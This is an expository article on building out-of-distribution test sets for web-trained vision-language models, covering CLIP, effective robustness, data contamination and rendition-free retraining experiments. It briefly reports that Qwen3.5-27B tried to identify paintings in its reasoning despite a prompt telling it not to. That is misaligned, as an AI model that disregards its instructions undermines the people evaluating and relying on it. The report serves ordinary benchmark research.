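# Building out-of-distribution test sets for web-trained vision-language models

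## What counts as out of distribution for a vision-language model?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that relates images to text. Some VLMs score how well a caption fits an image, and others write answers to questions about an image. Developers train them on web-scale corpora, which contain hundreds of millions to billions of images with accompanying text, scraped from the web with little human filtering. LAION is a public example.

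An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set consists of images from a different distribution than the training data. Researchers use these sets to test whether a model still recognises things in pictures unlike those it was trained on, since it will eventually receive such pictures in use. OOD sets were simple to build for the image classifiers of the 2010s, which were mostly trained on curated photographs, so drawings and noisy photographs were new to them. A web-scale corpus contains drawings and noisy photographs too, so a vision-language model may do well on them simply because it was trained on similar images.

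### Contrastive and generative models

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the standard example of a contrastive VLM. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Its image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers (an embedding), and its text encoder does the same for a text. At each training step, the encoders process a batch of $N$ images and their $N$ texts, which can be paired in $N^2$ ways, $N$ of them real. Training adjusts both encoders so that the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings is high for the real pairs and low for the other $N^2 - N$. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, so each image was compared with its own text and 32,767 others.

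This training also yields a classifier for free. Suppose the task is to tell dogs from cats and horses. The tester writes one sentence per class ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat", "a photo of a horse") and runs each through the text encoder. The image encoder embeds the test picture, and the class whose sentence lies closest to it is the prediction. If $u$ is the embedding of the image and $v_k$ that of the sentence for class $k$, the probability of class $k$ is

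$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(u, v_k)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(u, v_j)/\tau)},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ is a number, learned in training, that sets how sharply the probabilities favour the closest sentence. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the model needs no labelled examples of the task. The best CLIP model of 2021 reached 76.2% on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. That matched the original ResNet-50, an image classifier whose training had used all 1.28 million of ImageNet's labelled training images.

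The wording of the prompt affects accuracy. The word "crane" alone could mean a bird or a machine, and Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the label alone. Averaging the embeddings of 80 different templates added another 3.5 points. For satellite images, prompts that mentioned a satellite photo worked better. A test that replaces photographs with paintings but keeps "a photo of" in the prompt therefore changes both the images and how well the prompt describes them.

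A generative VLM such as GPT-4o answers in text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, divides them into three components. A visual encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, often by cutting it into small square patches and computing one vector for each. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The third component connects the two, so that the probability of each new token depends on the image, the question and the answer so far.

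A vision-language model that answers in text does not give a score for every class, so testers usually ask it questions. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai et al., 2026) contains about 40,000 yes-or-no items, each pairing an image with an object category, plus harder questions that require counting and reasoning. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein et al., 2025) tests GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a task with 16 possible answers, including bird, chair and snake. Random guessing gets 50% of yes-or-no questions right but only about 6% of questions with 16 answers, so a score of 55% is poor on the first task and respectable on the second.

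### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Test data can differ from training data in two ways. Write $X$ for the image and $Y$ for its correct label. Under covariate shift the distribution of images changes while the relation between image and label stays the same:

$$P_{\text{train}}(X) \neq P_{\text{test}}(X), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid X) = P_{\text{test}}(Y \mid X).$$

A watercolour of a dog is an example of covariate shift for a model that has only seen photographs, because the picture looks different but the right answer is still "dog". Under semantic shift, the labels are new. If a classifier has learned only cats and dogs and the test picture shows a pangolin, none of its possible answers is right, and the best it can do is flag the picture as unfamiliar.

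Covariate shift is the subject here. Lin and colleagues argue that semantic shift is hard to set up for a VLM because it presupposes a list of the categories that the model knows. A classifier trained on ImageNet has such a list, with 1,000 entries, but a model trained on captions from the open web does not. Even an unusual category, such as pangolins, very likely appears in some of those captions.

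Lin and colleagues respond by redefining OOD. They count an image-category pair as OOD if the model probably learned it poorly in training, either because the object is marginal to the scene or because it appears in an unusual form. They look for such pairs by running contrastive models and picking out anomalous scores. This method finds hard items, but those items are not necessarily rare. A half-hidden chair at the edge of a street scene could qualify, even though such chairs are common in web images. Below, we use OOD in its distributional sense.

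The covariate shifts considered here are corruptions and style shifts. A corruption is a fixed image operation, such as noise, blur or tiling, that degrades or disrupts a photograph at a chosen severity. A style shift changes how a scene is rendered, for example from a photograph to an oil painting or sketch, and is meant to preserve the content.

The second half of the definition, that $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same, can fail. A dog remains visible in a photograph with a little noise, but enough noise turns it into a grey field that could have come from any photograph. The label "dog" then records only what the file used to show, and a model that misses it has made no perceptual mistake. A painting algorithm can also make a small object unrecognizable by smearing it into the background. To check whether a label still applies, researchers can test whether people can still name the object. Li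 and colleagues did this with 19 participants in a laboratory, using distortions that ranged from nearly harmless to so strong that either people or a reference model could only guess.

### Out of distribution for which model?

Whether an image is OOD depends on the training set as much as on the image. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reports that ImageNet's annotators were told to take "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." ImageNet therefore contains almost no sketches, and a test set of sketches is OOD for a classifier trained only on ImageNet. LAION had no annotators to exclude sketches, so the same test set may not be OOD for a model trained on LAION.

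*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) estimates how much of ImageNet and LAION consists of renditions, meaning sketches, paintings and other non-photographic depictions. The team labelled thousands of images by hand, trained classifiers to separate natural images from renditions, and ran them on ImageNet's training set and on LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without its near-duplicates. Renditions made up at least 0.4% of ImageNet and at least 7.9% of LAION-200M when the classifiers were set strictly enough that 98% of their positive predictions on validation data were correct. With ordinary settings, the estimates were 1.2% and 13.9%.

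Both datasets contain renditions, but by the strict figure ImageNet has about 5,000 and LAION-200M has 16 million. LAION-200M therefore has more renditions than ImageNet has images, and it would be odd to call a sketch OOD for a model trained on LAION-200M just because it was OOD for an ImageNet classifier. Domain contamination is the presence in training data of images of the same kind as the test images, even if the test images themselves are absent.

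For many widely used models, nobody outside the company can do this count. Lin and colleagues point out that most mainstream VLMs are either closed or released as parameters without the training data. A claim that a test set is OOD for GPT-4o is therefore an inference, usually from what a public corpus such as LAION contains.

Four test sets from the period when ImageNet was the usual training set come up again and again:

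- ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applies 15 types of corruption at five severities to ImageNet's validation photographs.
- ImageNet-R, by Hendrycks and colleagues, holds 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, from paintings and cartoons to embroidery, origami and tattoos.
- ImageNet-Sketch, by Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, has 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, most of them found through Google image searches for "sketch of" plus the class name.
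- DomainNet, by Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, contains about 0.6 million images of 345 categories in six domains: clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches.

ImageNet-C differs from the other three in how its images were made. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift synthetic if someone made the test images by modifying existing ones, and natural if the images are unmodified. By that definition, ImageNet-C is synthetic, and so are photographs that an algorithm has redrawn as paintings, while paintings by human artists are natural. A synthetic set has the advantage that every test image has an original showing the same objects, so a change of objects cannot explain a fall in accuracy. ImageNet-R has no such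 pairs, so accuracy on it could also fall because the objects it shows, such as its strawberries, are harder to recognize.

### Three ways to measure the damage

The simplest measure is the absolute drop, which is accuracy on ordinary data minus accuracy on shifted data, in percentage points. Relative accuracy is shifted accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on the 200 classes of ImageNet-R. It classified 92.1% of the ordinary photographs and 36.1% of the renditions correctly, an absolute drop of 56 points and a relative accuracy of 39%.

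Both measures have trouble when models of different quality are compared. In general, a classifier that does better on ordinary photographs also does better on shifted ones. If a new model beats an old one on sketches, it may have become more robust, or it may just be a better classifier. Taori and colleagues proposed effective robustness to separate the two. They took 78 standard ImageNet models and plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted test set against its accuracy on the ordinary one. On ImageNetV2, a later re-collection of the ImageNet test set, the points fell almost exactly on a line. The line gives the shifted accuracy that one should expect from a model of a given ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond that:

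$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)),$$

where $\beta$ is the prediction from the line. A model on the line scores zero.

The line is straight only after the accuracies are rescaled. Taori and colleagues used the logit, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$ for an accuracy $a$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses the probit, a similar transformation based on the normal distribution. On the logit scale, the baseline is $\text{logit}(\beta(a)) = w \, \text{logit}(a) + b$, with $w$ and $b$ fitted to the baseline models.

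This example, with invented numbers, shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose the fitted line has $w = 1$ and $b = -\ln 3$, which divides the odds of a correct answer by three. A model with 90% ordinary accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, so the line predicts odds of 3 to 1, or 75% accuracy, on the shifted data. A model with 75% ordinary accuracy has odds of 3 to 1, so the line predicts even odds, or 50% accuracy.

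| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 90% | 75% |
| Shifted accuracy | 70% | 55% |
| Absolute drop | 20 points | 20 points |
| Relative accuracy | 78% | 73% |
| Shifted accuracy predicted by the line | 75% | 50% |
| Effective robustness | −5 points | +5 points |

Models A and B have the same absolute drop, but A has the better relative accuracy. B has the higher effective robustness because it does better on the shifted images than expected from its modest ordinary accuracy, while A does worse than expected from its own. Someone choosing a model to deploy would still take A, which gets more of the shifted images right. Effective robustness is for finding out whether a change in training or design has made models less sensitive to the shift.

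CLIP first stood out by this measure. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that typical ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose about 6. Radford and colleagues reported that zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy across seven natural shifts.

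Part of that advantage depends on which data one calls ordinary. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set for both. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test set, but the ImageNet models did when the ordinary test set was drawn from YFCC. A model scores lower on an ordinary set that does not match its training data, so the fitted line predicts a low shifted accuracy and an unremarkable result looks better than expected. When Shi and colleagues instead fitted a plane that predicts shifted accuracy from both ordinary sets, most of the apparent gains of CLIP-like models shrank. This correction needs a test set that matches each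 model's training data, and outsiders cannot draw one for a closed model.

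## Why is naturally unseen test data hard to find?

Web-scale training data lacks very few kinds of pictures, so it is hard to build an OOD test set by collecting kinds that it lacks. *Perception Encoder* (2025) trained its contrastive model on 5.4 billion public image-text pairs. In a corpus of 5 billion images, a kind of picture that occurs once in a million still appears about 5,000 times, roughly four times the number of training images in an average ImageNet class.

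Looking through a sample does little to rule such pictures out. Suppose a researcher inspects $n$ random images from the corpus and finds none of the kind in question. If that kind makes up a share $p$ of the corpus, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. Setting the chance to 5% gives the highest share that the empty sample leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

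By the rule of three, after 10,000 images without a hit, the share could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which is 1.5 million images in a corpus of 5 billion. To lower that bound to 5,000 images, the researcher would have to inspect 3 million, which takes 35 days without a break at one image per second. A keyword search finds examples faster, but it misses images whose captions do not mention the feature, so an empty result is only weak evidence that the corpus has none.

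### Rare categories

Even if an object rarely appears on the web, nobody can confirm that it is new to a VLM without a list of the categories the model has learned. Lin and colleagues add that very rare categories often have little practical relevance.

Rare categories also test vocabulary more than robustness to covariate shift. A model that cannot name an obscure part of a loom may represent the part's shape well and fail only because it has not learned the word.

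### Newly taken photographs

A photograph taken today cannot be in a corpus collected last year. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built the *ObjectNet* test set entirely from new photographs, though their main aim was to avoid relying on web photographs, which tend to show objects in typical places and from typical angles. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to photograph household objects at home. For each picture, software randomly chose a room, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, and the worker lined the object up with a box drawn on the phone's screen. The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 images, of which the team kept 50,000. In 23% of the submissions, the worker did not have the object and photographed a picture of it on a screen instead.

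ObjectNet covers 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113, six ImageNet classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Accuracy differed by about 20 points between the best and worst rotations, and by about 15 points each for backgrounds and viewpoints. Most of the drop disappeared when Barbu and colleagues kept only the favourable rotations, backgrounds and viewpoints.

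*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) offers another explanation. ImageNet classifiers learned from pictures of single objects, but an ObjectNet photograph may show several things in a room, which could account for the drop. Barbu and colleagues say that their objects are centred and rarely hidden, but a photograph of a centred teapot can still include a kettle. Under either explanation, the classifiers struggled with how the scenes were composed, and it mattered little that the files were new.

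Models trained on billions of images now handle these scenes well. Development versions of the model in *Perception Encoder* scored between 85.8% and 87.7% on the ObjectNet classes that are also in ImageNet, and between 83.2% and 83.7% on ImageNet. The comparison is loose because the ImageNet figure covers all 1,000 classes, but the drop is no longer close to 40 points. Barbu and colleagues give a preliminary figure of about 95% for people, based on seven annotators.

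Several things could explain the improvement. Random cropping, brightness changes and mirroring during training added 2.4 points on ObjectNet. The web corpus also contains many casual snapshots of household objects, and it may contain ObjectNet itself, which has been online since 2019. We can't tell from the scores alone how much each of these contributed.

Researchers still use ObjectNet as an OOD set. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists it as one of five such sets for models fine-tuned on ImageNet. The label is reasonable relative to ImageNet, but it does not account for the web images the models saw before fine-tuning.

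### Images uploaded after training

Pictures uploaded since the model's training cut-off are a cheaper source of new images. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automates their collection for MMBench, a widely used question-answering benchmark for VLMs. The system restricts Google image searches to the past year and samples recent uploads from Flickr. Other models then write questions about the images, and a text-only model checks each answer by trying to derive it from the output of image-analysis tools. One update takes one to two hours and costs about \$30. The resulting set has 5,900 questions, and 96% of the answers were correct in a manual check.

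Liu and colleagues also matched the old benchmark's appearance to make the new version comparable. Before any search, a VLM examines a sample of the old benchmark and lists recurring patterns, including visual style. A judging model compares the top ten results of each search with those patterns and the purpose of the task. If fewer than seven pass, a language model rewrites the query, for up to three rounds. The matching worked reasonably well. Across six models, average scores on the two versions correlated at 0.89, although the correlation was only 0.52 when they compared scores task by task.

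This matching makes the result unsuitable as an OOD test, since the system looks for new content in the old style. The system does protect against sample contamination (copies of the test images in the training data), and Liu and colleagues found weaker signs of memorization than on the original MMBench. The protection is imperfect because people repost old pictures and an upload date does not show when an image was made. Dropping the matching step would not make the test much more OOD, as most of what people uploaded this year looks like what they uploaded last year.

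### Specialized sensors and fields

Infrared cameras and X-ray scanners produce images that look very different from ordinary photographs. *BenchLMM* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested the VLMs of the time on such images, along with artworks and images from specialized applications such as driving. ChatGPT graded each answer between 0 and 1 by its similarity to the reference answer. The table gives average scores in percent for three of the models. GPT-4V refused the medical images.

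| Images | GPT-4V | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InstructBLIP-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 81.5 | 74.6 | 72.7 |
| Infrared street scenes | 55.0 | 52.1 | 40.8 |
| Security X-rays | 50.0 | 51.5 | 24.6 |
| Medical X-rays | refused | 55.9 | 56.6 |
| MRI scans | refused | 33.7 | 20.9 |
| CT scans | refused | 43.1 | 43.4 |

The models did much worse on images from unusual sensors, but it is unclear why they did worse on the medical ones. The questions ask about organs and diseases, and a person with perfect eyesight but no medical training would also fail many of them. A low score could reflect missing medical knowledge rather than poor robustness.

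Cai and colleagues anticipate this objection and point to the security X-rays, where scores also fell even though recognizing a gun or a knife in luggage takes only common knowledge. This is a fair reply, but the test sets also differ in their questions. InstructBLIP scored more than twice as high on medical X-rays as on security X-rays, although the medical ones should need more expertise, so the choice of questions probably matters a great deal.

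Cai and colleagues got more informative results by telling the models to determine the style of the image before answering. LLaVA gained 11.3 points on security X-rays and 6.6 on infrared images, but only 4.6 on CT scans and almost nothing on MRI scans and medical X-rays. This would make sense if LLaVA's errors on security images came from their appearance, while many of its medical errors came from a lack of medical knowledge. But InstructBLIP didn't show this pattern, gaining 0.2 points on security X-rays and 4.1 on MRI scans.

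The same confusion affects the application images. GPT-4V scored only 35.8% on driving scenes, where it had to choose the car's next action. Cai and colleagues suggest two quite different reasons, that the traffic signs were hard to read and that the task required driving knowledge.

Specialized images may also have appeared in training data. BenchLMM, for example, reuses public datasets that a training corpus may contain. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) found that many patient cases in several pathology benchmarks also appeared in the training data of pathology VLMs. These benchmarks draw on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of tumour data. The overlap was greater when the audit counted cases from the same contributing institutions, and it inflated the scores of several published models. A small field may depend on one large public archive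 for both training and testing, which makes contamination more likely than in everyday photography.

### Historical paintings

Old paintings look more promising because they show people, animals and buildings that a model can name, in styles that no camera produces. Gavrikov, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 150 of them for *VisualOverload* from museums around the world through Google Arts & Culture, an online collection of artworks. They were mainly interested in crowded scenes, so they picked paintings full of figures and subplots.

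Paintings suited this purpose partly because they are sharp from foreground to background, whereas photographs often blur one or the other. They are also out of copyright, and they don't tend to put the subject in the centre as web photographs do. Gavrikov and colleagues add that the number of historical paintings is finite, so developers cannot raise scores just by crawling more of them.

Six annotators wrote 2,720 questions that had to be answerable from the picture without knowledge of art. Some ask for a count or the text of an inscription, and others offer four options. Yes-or-no questions come in opposite pairs, such as "Is it day?" and "Is it night?", and a model scores only if it gets both right. To find questions that a model could answer without the picture, the team gave three strong VLMs only the text. When all three answered a question correctly, the team used Gemini 2.5 Pro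 to look for giveaways in the wording, then removed the worst cases. They also rechecked the reference answer wherever few models' answers had matched it.

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, scored highest of the 37 models, with 69.5%. The best model with downloadable parameters, InternVL3 38B, scored 67.6%. The table compares them with a guesser that always answers opposite questions consistently, and with InternVL3 without an image. All figures except the number of questions are percentages.

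| Task | Questions | Consistent guessing | InternVL3, no image | InternVL3 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | 150 | 25.0 | 30.0 | 76.7 | 74.0 |
| Colours of objects | 149 | 25.0 | 34.9 | 78.5 | 69.8 |
| Counting | 559 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 35.4 | 36.7 |
| Reading text | 118 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 45.8 | 61.0 |
| Reasoning | 356 | 42.5 | 36.6 | 69.8 | 75.1 |
| Overall scene | 1,388 | 50.0 | 24.2 | 92.2 | 94.7 |
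| All | 2,720 | 27.2 | 22.8 | 67.6 | 69.5 |

Both models answered almost all questions about the overall scene, such as whether it contains animals, but failed at most of the counting. The counts were often far off, since accepting any answer within 10% of the true number raised average accuracy by only 1.6 points. When reading inscriptions, models often corrected the spelling, for example turning "accidunt" into "accident". o3 scored only 19.6% on the hardest questions, but Gavrikov and colleagues defined those as the questions that at most 20% of the models' responses got right, so the low score is largely a result of the definition.

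Gavrikov and colleagues argue that the painted style does not cause this difficulty. They plotted how accuracy varied from painting to painting for three models. They reasoned that many images would have an accuracy near zero if the models could not cope with paintings, but the models scored well above chance on most images. The team concluded that the difficulty lies in the questions and visual details. As further support, they noted that the models answered opposite questions less consistently for reasoning than for scene questions.

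This argument rules out only a total failure on paintings. Suppose a hypothetical model would answer 85% of the questions correctly on photographs of the same scenes, and the painted style lowers its accuracy by 15 points on every image. Its accuracies would cluster around 70%, with none near zero, and the plot would look much like the published ones. Differences between tasks don't show whether style matters either, because brushwork could obscure a distant face but still leave a harbour easy to recognise. Isolating the effect of style would require photographs of the same scenes with the same questions, and no such photographs exist for scenes like a village fair in 1560.

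In BenchLMM, Cai and colleagues found that GPT-4V scored 81.5% on ordinary photographs and 58.2% on paintings, but the paintings showed different scenes. To compare styles on similar scenes, they had DALL-E 3, an image generator from OpenAI, redraw the photographs in several styles. In the painting style, LLaVA-1.5-13B fell from 74.6% to 52.4% and InstructBLIP-13B from 72.7% to 61.3%. The redrawn images kept a similar layout, but an image generator can easily add or remove a fork, which makes the original answer to "How many forks?" wrong. Some of the drop in scores may come from such changes.

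It is also doubtful that the paintings in VisualOverload are unseen. Gavrikov and colleagues describe the images as entirely new and say that this prevents leakage from training corpora. The questions were new, and the images may be new to benchmarks, but the images were already on a public website, and LAION alone contains millions of renditions of paintings. When the team later had Qwen3.5-27B judge which of two paintings was more crowded, it sometimes tried to identify the works in its reasoning, although the prompt told it not to. These attempts do not prove that the model had seen the paintings, but they weaken the claim that the images are new.

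### Undisclosed training data

These doubts would be easier to settle if testers could search the training data of the leading models. In BenchLMM, for example, GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5-13B did about equally well on satellite images and on finding product defects, but on questions about the next move in a video game, GPT-4V scored 74.0% and LLaVA 21.4%. Cai and colleagues conjecture that OpenAI had trained GPT-4V on similar game data. GPT-4V may also just have been better at planning, and only OpenAI could check whether the training data included such games.

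Even a developer with full access may be unable to certify that a test set is new to a model. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a filter that removes test items from multimodal training data. The filter does not remove what the language model memorized in its earlier training. It also flags a training item only if both the image and the text match a test item, because the same picture with a different question is useful training material. That rule makes sense for a benchmark of questions but is too weak for a test of unfamiliar images, since a model could still train on every test picture.

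### The ageing of published test sets

A test set that is unseen when it is released may be included in the next web crawl. *PuzzleBench* (2025) cites earlier work that found severe overlap between the images in existing benchmarks and pre-training data, and proposes generating new visual puzzles for each evaluation.

In 2019, Barbu and colleagues anticipated that test images could end up in training data. They released ObjectNet under a licence that forbids training on it, and they put a one-pixel red border around every image so that a reverse image search could reveal copies in other datasets. The border helps only when the other dataset can be searched, and web crawlers can collect the images despite the licence.

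Gavrikov and colleagues keep the answers to VisualOverload private. Testers submit their models' responses to a server, which limits daily submissions so that nobody can work out the answers by trial and error. But the paintings and questions are public, and a model can become familiar with a style of picture without seeing the answers. Keeping the images private too would stop crawlers, but anyone who tests a closed model has to send the images to the company that runs it.

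The other option is to replace the set regularly. Barbu and colleagues designed their platform to let them collect ObjectNet again. The original submissions cost about \$24,000 in wages, excluding checking, based on their figures of 1.5 minutes per photograph and \$10 an hour. An MMBench-Live update costs \$30, but only because it uses pictures already on the web.

A tester can also make pictures that the web is unlikely to contain. Li and colleagues did this with LAION-C, accepting that new corruptions might have to be "highly artificial" to count as out-of-distribution. The resulting images are less realistic than ObjectNet photographs, which resemble what a household robot would see. Few users will ever show a model a dog built out of hundreds of smaller pictures, for example.

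## How much of the models' robustness comes from having seen the test domain?

CLIP may do well on sketches and paintings because it can recognise objects in unfamiliar styles, or because it trained on millions of sketches and paintings. Benchmark scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, so several teams have trained CLIP models from scratch on data whose contents they controlled and measured what the models could still recognise.

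### The training images as the cause

CLIP differed from earlier ImageNet classifiers in several ways, any of which could have made it more robust. In 2022, Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, its distribution (which images it contains), the captions used in training, the prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss.

ImageNet-Captions was built to isolate the effect of captions on robustness. It pairs 463,622 labeled ImageNet training images with their original titles, descriptions and tags from Flickr, the source of many ImageNet photographs. When accuracy under distribution shift was plotted against ordinary accuracy, models trained on the captions, as CLIP is, fell on roughly the same line as models trained on the class labels of the same images. The captions had therefore added no effective robustness. Starting from the text encoder of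 OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but did not lift the models above the line.

The team also removed most of the language from a dataset of 15 million captioned Flickr images from YFCC. CLIP does show effective robustness when trained on this dataset. The team trained a model first on the images alone, then with 1.7 million class labels found by searching the captions for class names. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on the same images with full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and its effective robustness was similar.

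Fang and colleagues ruled out training set size because earlier work had found that training on a random subset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. In over a hundred experiments with prompts, any gain in effective robustness came with a large loss of accuracy, and mixing a model's answers with random guesses had the same effect. Contrastive losses applied to ImageNet images added little or no effective robustness, so the training distribution was the remaining explanation.

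The weakest part of this evidence is the models' low accuracy. The most accurate model trained on the original Flickr captions alone got 31.5% on ImageNet and only 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, where a moderate effect of captions would be hard to see. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) also notes that the experiments were in the low-accuracy regime. Even if the training distribution is the cause, the reason could be that a wide variety of photographs teaches a model to recognise shapes in any style, or simply that the web data contains pictures like the test images.

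### Removing near-copies of the test images

The most direct form of overlap is sample contamination. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, measured image similarity by the cosine between CLIP embeddings. They found that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy was about 35% on sketches with no similar image in LAION and up to 69% on those with a duplicate.

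This correlation does not prove that the duplicates helped, because a sketch with many similar images on the web may also be typical and easy. The team therefore removed the similar images and retrained CLIP.

They wanted a version of LAION that was no closer to the test images than ImageNet is. For each test image $t$, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and used that similarity as a limit. They then deleted every LAION image $x$ that exceeded the limit for at least one test image:

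$$s(t, x) > \max_{z \,\in\, \text{ImageNet}} s(t, z).$$

The starting dataset combined LAION-200M with the ImageNet training images, about 201 million images in total. Matching ImageNet's distance from ImageNet-Sketch required deleting 8.3 million images, and matching its distances from six test sets at once required deleting 12.4 million. The table shows the retrained models' accuracy in percent.

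| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Images close to ImageNet-Sketch deleted | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Images close to ImageNet-R deleted | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Images close to any of the six sets deleted | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP without the images closest to ImageNet-Sketch, and its accuracy on the sketches fell by 5.4 points to 44.8%. Based on the trend for ImageNet-trained models, a model with its ImageNet accuracy of 68.3% should get only about 14%. The researchers concluded that highly similar images explain only a small part of CLIP's performance, and credited the scale and diversity of its data with much of the rest.

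The deletions removed almost none of the domain contamination, because the limit applies to single images and mixes content with style. Suppose a test image is a sketch of a dog and the closest ImageNet image is a photograph of the same breed. A nearly identical dog sketch in LAION exceeds the limit and is deleted. A sketch of a giraffe, which is not an ImageNet class, shares only its style with the test image, so it probably stays. A model can learn from many such drawings how a few lines represent a body, and apply this to the dogs it knows from photographs.

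The team saw this gap and said they were not measuring true OOD performance. Deleting a whole domain would have required a nearly perfect classifier for it, and they were unsure where the domain ends. It is unclear, for example, whether a tattoo or a small drawing on a photographed mug counts as a sketch. The difference between new samples and new domains also matters outside vision. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) reports that forecasting models still benefited from familiarity with a domain when tested on data recorded after they had all been trained.

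### Sorting LAION into photographs and renditions

In 2024, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, an overlapping team, built the missing classifier for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. One annotator labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M as natural, rendition or ambiguous, correcting a rough classifier's suggestions at 750 to 1,000 images an hour.

The labelling rule classed images that preserve fine texture as natural, even if they were grainy or had a watermark, and images with flat or simplified textures as renditions. High-quality computer renders also counted as natural, so the class was not limited to photographs. The ambiguous class covered collages, images that consist mainly of text, and tattoos with a lot of visible skin. Two more annotators relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority vote agreed with the original label for 93% of them.

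The team trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labels and kept the rest for validation and testing. They chose one classifier to find natural images and another to find renditions, and used both at the strict setting mentioned earlier (98% of positive predictions correct). The classifiers found only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions in the validation set. They left 64% of the images in LAION-200M unassigned. The rest formed two datasets, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million.

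The same classifiers could now measure how many renditions the 2023 deletions had missed. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the version of LAION pruned for all six test sets, compared with 7.9% before pruning. About 12 million of the original 16 million clear renditions, or three quarters, had survived.

The test sets also mixed natural images with renditions. Among 1,000 hand-labelled images from DomainNet's painting domain, 101 were natural images, and among 1,000 from its photograph domain, 111 were renditions. A model that can only handle photographs would therefore score higher on the painting domain than it should. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used their classifiers to clean the test sets, which cut ImageNet-Sketch from about 51,000 images to 35,000 and ImageNet-R from 30,000 to 16,000.

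### Training without renditions

With these datasets, the team could train CLIP on almost no renditions. They trained ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP architectures, from scratch on LAION-Natural. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on a random sample of 57 million images from LAION-200M. By the estimates above, this sample contained between 4.5 and 7.9 million renditions. They also trained two models on versions of LAION-Natural in which renditions replaced 13 million or 16 million of the images. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five cleaned sets of natural images and seven cleaned sets of renditions.

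| Training data (57 million images) | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million renditions swapped in | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million renditions swapped in | 38.6 | 42.1 |

Dividing the accuracy of the LAION-Natural model by that of the random-sample model gives

$$\frac{17.81}{39.58} \approx 0.45 \text{ on renditions}, \qquad \frac{39.72}{36.99} \approx 1.07 \text{ on natural images}.$$

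When trained without renditions, CLIP lost 55% of its accuracy on renditions and none on natural images. On the original test sets, the loss on renditions was 46%, so the stray photographs in those sets had made the loss look smaller.

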